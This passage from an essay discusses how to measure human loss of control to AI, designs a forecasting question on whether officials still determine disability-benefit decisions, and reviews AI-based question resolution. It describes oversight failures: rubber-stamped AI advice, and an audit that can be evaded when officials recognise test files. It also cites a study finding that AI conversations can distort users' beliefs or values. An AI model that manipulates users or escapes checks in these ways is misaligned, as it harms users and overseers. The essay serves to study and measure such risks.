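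Several of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest are open to this objection. AI's share of GDP, and the share of popular books and films that AI makes, could rise because people direct huge teams of agents towards things they want. They also propose the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can understand them, but if everyone has an AI system that explains the law well, citizens could understand complicated laws better than they understand simple ones now. The fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised, come closer to measuring control, though it also matters whether the owners can reverse those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helpful AI use and harmful displacement as an open research question.

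*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by their argument, aims to collect recent news and indicators of AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and society. It could help people see where AI is spreading, but these indicators can rise even if people's influence doesn't fall. Krueger suggests combining such figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in the relevant job or industry.

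Cotra's thresholds do better on this point. In the hypothetical AI company, people and AI together achieve 50% more in 2028 than in 2026, yet removing the people would still reduce progress by 98%. A measure of AI use would rise over those two years, even though the company's dependence on its staff would hardly change.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to measure harm separately from use. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might give someone false beliefs, make moral judgments on their behalf, or lead them to act against their own values. Deferring to the AI or losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these effects. By this standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered, and a programmer who has Claude write all their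 code isn't necessarily disempowered either.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The risks were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where some users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. In conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It isn't clear why, since the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

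Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time, so they could mostly measure the potential for harm rather than what people did next. Their method also wouldn't detect a loss of collective power. A citizen could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values in every conversation and still have no say in how AI runs her country.

Their results also suggest a problem with Krueger's interviews. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to the average conversation. Some later regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". An interviewer who spoke to them right after the conversation might have heard only that the AI was helpful.

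## Writing a milestone on control: a worked example

The Personal Independence Payment is the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England and Wales. A health professional employed by a contractor usually assesses the claimant and writes a report. An official at the Department for Work and Pensions then decides whether to pay, and how much. Claimants who disagree can ask the department to reconsider, and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

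Will people still decide most disability-benefit claims at the end of 2032? These claims are a good subject for a milestone on control because they involve many similar decisions, the Department for Work and Pensions keeps records of them, and an outside body reviews some of them. A first attempt at a forecasting question might be "According to the Department for Work and Pensions, will AI, rather than caseworkers, decide most disability-benefit claims by the end of 2032?" This question would get a wrong answer, or none, in several plausible futures, even though it is short and sounds clear.

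### Faults in the first attempt

In 2019, a forecasting project released a database of 76 questions about AI, with a list of common faults in such questions. The first attempt has at least three of those faults.

The milestone is underspecified because it doesn't say who "decides" a claim when AI drafts the decision and an official signs it. It could also resolve spuriously, meaning that an event fits its wording but not its intent. The database's example is a question about deaths in the South China Sea, which would resolve Yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. Similarly, the department might let software renew the awards of people whose conditions can't improve. If it counted renewals as claims, AI would "decide" most claims while officials still handled every hard case.

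The third fault is that the answer may depend on something trivial. A question about when AI would master the game *Angry Birds* turned out to depend mainly on whether anyone competent would enter a little-known yearly competition. The first attempt could similarly depend on how late a government computer project runs, and better wording can't do much about that.

### What counts as a decision

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list Sempere wrote in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines automation without using job titles. It measures automation by how many fewer hours people would need in a later year to produce everything they produced in 2023, or close substitutes. Sempere guesses that by this measure about 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, though secretaries still exist.

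Benefits work produces payments and refusals, so the question can define a decision as anything that starts, refuses, changes or stops a payment to someone because of a disability or long-term illness, whichever office does it. A renewal that leaves the payment unchanged doesn't count. Scotland has already replaced the Personal Independence Payment with its own benefit, run by a different agency, so the question should allow for the same change in England and Wales.

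The construct is the share of decisions that a person determines. A person determines a decision if they know enough about the case to judge it, and if judging it differently would have changed the outcome. The share is then

H = u + a × c

where u is the share of decisions that people make without any input from AI, a is the share that they make after seeing AI's advice, and c is the share of those advised cases in which the official knows enough to reject bad advice. Software makes the remaining decisions alone. If officials make 10% of decisions without AI and 80% with it, and could catch bad advice half the time, H is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 50%.

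### An audit, appeals and outages

The department's records can supply u and a, but not c, because a low override rate can come from officials carefully reviewing good advice or from officials never checking it. An audit can measure c directly by planting wrong recommendations in test files for invented claimants, so no real person loses a payment.

Officials who change recommendations at random will catch some errors by luck, so half the test files should contain correct recommendations. Suppose officials understand a share E of the files and, among the rest, change a share r at random. If the only choice is to pay or refuse, they correct E + (1 − E)r of the wrong recommendations and wrongly change (1 − E)r of the right ones. The difference is E, the catch rate c in the formula. For example, officials who correct 70% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly change 10% of the right ones have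 a catch rate of 60%.

The result also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. The auditor should use only files that at least four out of five experienced officials judged correctly without AI in 2028, when such officials are still easy to find. With 1,200 files, the margin of error on a catch rate of 60% is about five percentage points. The results will be misleading if officials learn to recognise test files, and the audit will stop if nobody funds it.

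Officials can't distort appeals by recognising tests, since the claimants are real. The useful figure is how many decisions per 1,000 a tribunal reverses on evidence the official already had. Suppose AI wrongly recommends refusal in 10% of cases, and every claimant refused by mistake appeals and wins. If officials catch 80% of the mistakes, the tribunal reverses 20 decisions per 1,000. If they catch only 20%, it reverses 80. But if AI's error rate also falls to 2.5%, the figure returns to 20, even though officials have mostly stopped checking. Appeals are therefore a poor guide to how well officials check AI's recommendations when AI is improving. The figure can also fall because claimants give up appealing.

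AI outages show whether officials can still do the work without it, but short ones are a poor test, so randomly chosen offices should work without AI for a fortnight each year. The indicator is the number of decisions each official makes in that fortnight compared with a normal one. It doesn't show whether officials use their skills when AI is available, and it will fall if AI makes normal work much faster. But better advice or recognisable test files wouldn't affect it much.

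All three measures should start by 2028, so that each has a baseline and several years of overlap before the question resolves. Somebody has to agree to fund them before the question opens.

### When to stop trusting the audit

The question needs one trigger for the audit ending and another, like the extra trigger in the LIBOR contracts, for the audit continuing but no longer being representative. To test whether officials recognise the test files, the auditor can mix them with real ones and see how often officials can tell which is which. The other two indicators provide a further check on the audit. If it indicates that people are in control, but reversals have doubled and officials can barely work without AI, something is probably wrong with the audit.

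After a trigger, the best replacement is another audit with the same stored files. If the old and new audits overlap, the difference between them can serve as a correction. If there is no new audit, somebody has to use judgment.

This calls for a resolution council. Sempere's list uses one for many questions that no data source could settle, such as what share of US patents are for designs generated mainly by AI. The 2019 project also set up a council of AI researchers to settle hypothetical questions, such as whether AI could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It very probably could, but a question about whether it had done so might never resolve Yes, because nobody had bothered to build the system.

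A council can drift too, especially if its members change. Metaculus may choose a "suitable replacement" for a member who is unavailable, but a new member may have a different idea of what control means. Fixed vignettes reduce this problem. Instead of choosing a number, the panel can compare real offices with a written case on the border between Yes and No:

> The official has the whole file and ten minutes. She always reads the AI's summary, opens the medical report in about half the cases, and corrects about half of the AI's mistakes.

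If officials in 2032 have more control than she does, the answer is Yes. The panel should rate this vignette and several others every year from 2028, so that a change in its standards becomes visible.

### The finished question

*Will people determine most disability-payment decisions in England and Wales in 2032?*

1. This question is about whether officials' own judgment still settles who gets disability payments. If the wording is unclear, choose the reading that best fits this purpose. If it is clear, follow it.
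2. A decision is anything that starts, refuses, changes or stops a public payment to someone in England and Wales because of a disability or long-term illness. It counts whichever organisation makes it and whatever the payment's name. Yearly increases for inflation don't count.
3. The score is H = u + a × c, for all decisions that take effect in 2032. The share u covers decisions that a person made without seeing anything AI had written about the case, including AI's contribution to a medical report. The share a covers decisions that a person made after seeing such material, with the power to change the outcome. Take both from case records.
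4. To measure c, an independent auditor puts 1,200 invented files into officials' ordinary work during the year. Half contain a wrong AI recommendation and half a right one. The catch rate c is the share of wrong recommendations that officials correct, minus the share of right ones that they change.
5. The question resolves Yes if H is above 50%, and No otherwise. If u alone is above 50%, or if u + a is 50% or less, the answer doesn't depend on c and needs no audit.
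6. Stop using the audit if any of these conditions holds:
   - no auditor completes it in 2032;
   - it covers organisations that make less than 80% of decisions;
   - officials can tell test files from real ones more than 60% of the time, when half are tests;
   - H is above 50%, but reversals on existing evidence have more than doubled since 2028, and officials' relative output in fortnights without AI has more than halved.
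7. In that case, use another independent audit that has the same files and scoring and meets the conditions in rule 6. If both audits ran in an earlier year while the old one met those conditions, correct the new result by the difference between them. If there is no such audit by 30 June 2033, the panel decides.
8. The panel has five members, none with a financial interest in the paying organisations or their AI suppliers. It examines 200 real case files, the last valid audit, appeals and fortnights without AI. It resolves the question by majority vote, by comparing officials' control with the border vignette. Each member names a successor in advance, and the remaining members fill any other vacancy.
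9. Annul the question only if there were fewer than 10,000 decisions in 2032, or if the panel has to decide and has fewer than three members.
10. The panel publishes the result by 30 September 2033, even if the forecasting platform has closed.

The first rule follows *Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong essay whose author argues, in a reply to a comment, that intent should decide between possible readings of an ambiguous question but shouldn't override clear wording.

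The annulment rule is narrow so that annulment distorts forecasts as little as possible. It could still matter here, for example if a universal basic income replaced disability payments. A separate question on whether the main one will be annulled would show how much this possibility affects the forecast.

### Five futures

The invented figures in this table show how the two versions would do. "People" and "AI" refer to who determines most decisions.

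| What happens by 2032 | True answer | First attempt | Finished question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department closes and local councils take over, with careful officials | People | No answer | People |
| Officials sign everything unread | AI | People | AI |
| Software starts most payments without a claim | AI | People | AI |
| The audit loses its funding, and officials later stop checking | AI | People | Probably people |
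| The government withdraws AI from benefits work | People | People | People |

When the department closes, it stops publishing its figures. A Metaculus administrator would look for a functional equivalent of those figures, but the councils may not publish one. The finished question covers the councils as soon as they start making decisions. If their officials make 95% of decisions with AI advice and have a catch rate of 70%, H is 67%.

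If officials sign everything without reading it, the first attempt counts every signature as a caseworker's decision. In the audit, they might correct 8% of the wrong recommendations and spoil none of the right ones, so H is 8%.

In the third future, software reads medical records and starts 70% of payments automatically. Officials still decide every claim that somebody submits, so the first attempt wrongly suggests that people are in charge. In the finished question, each automatic payment counts as a decision, so u + a is only 30% and the answer is No, however careful the officials are.

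The finished question fails in the fourth future. The last audit, in 2030, finds a catch rate of 65%. By 2032 the true rate is 30%, but AI makes fewer mistakes, so reversals on appeal haven't risen. Officials still do well in their fortnights without AI. The panel examines 200 real files, but signed files look much the same whether or not anyone has thought about them. The panel would probably conclude that little had changed. The best protection is to pay for the audit in advance, through 2032, with money that the department can't withdraw.

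Both versions are easy to resolve if AI is withdrawn. If that happens at the end of February, people make about 83% of the year's decisions without AI, so the finished question resolves Yes without an audit.

The finished question can also fail in a milder version of the third future. Suppose Parliament grants a flat payment to everyone with a listed diagnosis, and software only checks the list. Most payments are then automatic, so the question resolves No, even though elected politicians wrote the rule and doctors make the diagnoses. Excluding payments that the law fixes completely would avoid this error, but it would hide a real loss of control if AI later took over the diagnoses. It seems better to accept the error and state it next to the question.

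### Could AI write and resolve the question?

The finished question would take a lot of work, and AI can already do some of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors, which suggests an error rate of about 5% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

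The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulling, for an estimated rate of 3.9%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The comparison favors the AI system because its questions ran for three months at most, and sources have more time to disappear on longer questions.

Of the 1,499 questions, three needed annulling, and all three had lost their data source or never had a usable one. The AI system identified only one of the three, and without Claude it would have annulled none of the 1,499. When the agents had to check whether a US transport department page had listed any grants during a certain period, Gemini answered from the current page. Claude either determined that the current page couldn't answer the question or found archived copies. A question for 2032 needs a resolver that detects when a source is no longer reliable, so Gemini's tendency to accept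 whatever it finds is a serious weakness, though newer models may well be better at this.

Combining several models helps less than one might hope. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three different AI models the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. When the models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident wrong answers led other models to change correct ones.

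All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. This implies that the vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. Kota proposes settling the easy questions automatically and sending the others to people. For the benefits question, AI could watch for the triggers and collect the evidence every year, while the panel makes the judgments.

AI does fairly well even on disputed questions. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed contracts from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on such disputes, and the best model matched their final ruling 89.6% of the time. But that figure measures agreement with the voters, who may be wrong. In one dispute, people had traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's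 president had worn a "suit", an everyday word with no agreed definition. The voters settled on No, which infuriated traders who disagreed.

### The case for a short question

A critic could fairly object that hardly anyone will read ten rules before making a forecast. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) notes that precise definitions take a lot of effort, and that most forecasters are hobbyists who spend little time on each question. The audit alone would take officials 600 hours a year if each of the 1,200 test files took half an hour. Bosse and colleagues report that people need an average of 13 minutes to check a simple forecasting result by hand with AI's help.

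Long rules may also cause more disputes. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) examined 802,863 Polymarket contracts. Among those with dispute records, traders formally disputed 0.31%. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty went with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so rules five grades harder would have almost three times the odds. Contracts without an identifiable source had about five times higher odds of a dispute than those settled by an automatic data feed.

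The evidence on extra clauses is mixed. Contracts with any clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among these, those covering more cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous suspects that contract writers add such clauses when they expect trouble, which would explain both results. More than 40% of the contracts concerned cryptocurrency prices over 15-minute periods, so the results are weak evidence for a question about 2032.

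A dispute from January 2026 is a better argument for simple criteria. American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Quartz reported that traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. For a Yes, the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". President Trump said the United States would "run" the country, but Polymarket decided the raid didn't qualify, and the price of a Yes fell below 5%.

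Polymarket had another contract on whether Maduro would lose power by the end of the month. Its rules, reproduced on Struct's *Maduro out by January 31, 2026?*, listed observable events, including his detention. The raid clearly satisfied the detention rule, and one trader who had staked $32,000 on his removal made about $400,000, according to Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026). The invasion contract, however, required a judgment about what the American government intended. Human control is also a matter of judgment, so the benefits question could easily cause the same trouble.

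Short rules aren't necessarily clear, however. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a version of Claude would be the "top-ranked AI model" on a certain day. The rule was one sentence long and didn't name a ranking. Clear rules can also give the wrong answer. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on a North Korean missile launch, offered by the exchange Tradesports. The contract's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused to confirm the details for security reasons, so the contract resolved No.

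Simple counts are also easy to manipulate when money is at stake. The same essay describes a Polymarket contract on how many times the musician Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, with deletions subtracted from the total. Somebody tipped him a couple hundred dollars during a live stream and promised more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many of them, and at least one trader made $30,000.

A platform with short rules often has to add to them later. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found 1,549 official clarifications in Polymarket's records. Most came after the formal request for a ruling was created but before anybody proposed an outcome. Those contracts were adaptive too, but traders couldn't read the adaptation procedure in advance.

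*Systematizing Epistemics* compares the choice to the one between detailed rules and broad principles in accounting. Rules are useful when people don't trust whoever will apply them or need to know the result in advance, while principles cope better with situations nobody foresaw. One commenter objected that the flexibility of principles is hard to use outside a small group of like-minded people. The commenter had become less comfortable with Polymarket after it changed the criteria for a question about a US election.

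The choice between a panel and a rigid indicator also depends on the question's time horizon. Suppose a panel would give the wrong answer 15% of the time. A rigid indicator starts out accurate, but each year there is a 3% chance that it stops tracking its construct and gives the wrong answer from then on. After n years, its chance of being wrong is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 14% after five years and 17% after six, so the panel becomes the better choice in the sixth year. If AI is changing the institution quickly and the yearly chance is 10%, the rigid indicator has a 19% chance of being wrong after two years, which is already worse than the panel.

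A short, rigid question is therefore better for next year's official figures, markets where strangers bet large sums, and any observable fact that a stable source reports. The longer version is worth using when the question runs for many years, the institution is likely to change, and the people using the forecast care more about who has control than about scoring it quickly.

A forecasting platform can also use both. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions because those that matter most for policy may take decades to answer rigorously. For benefits, the platform could ask each year whether the next audit will find a catch rate above 60%, whether reversals on appeal will rise, and how many decisions the department will make without an official. Forecasters would then get regular feedback long before 2033. Sempere warns, though, that skill at short-term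 questions may not carry over to long-term ones. A forecaster who always predicts no change can score very well until a large change occurs.
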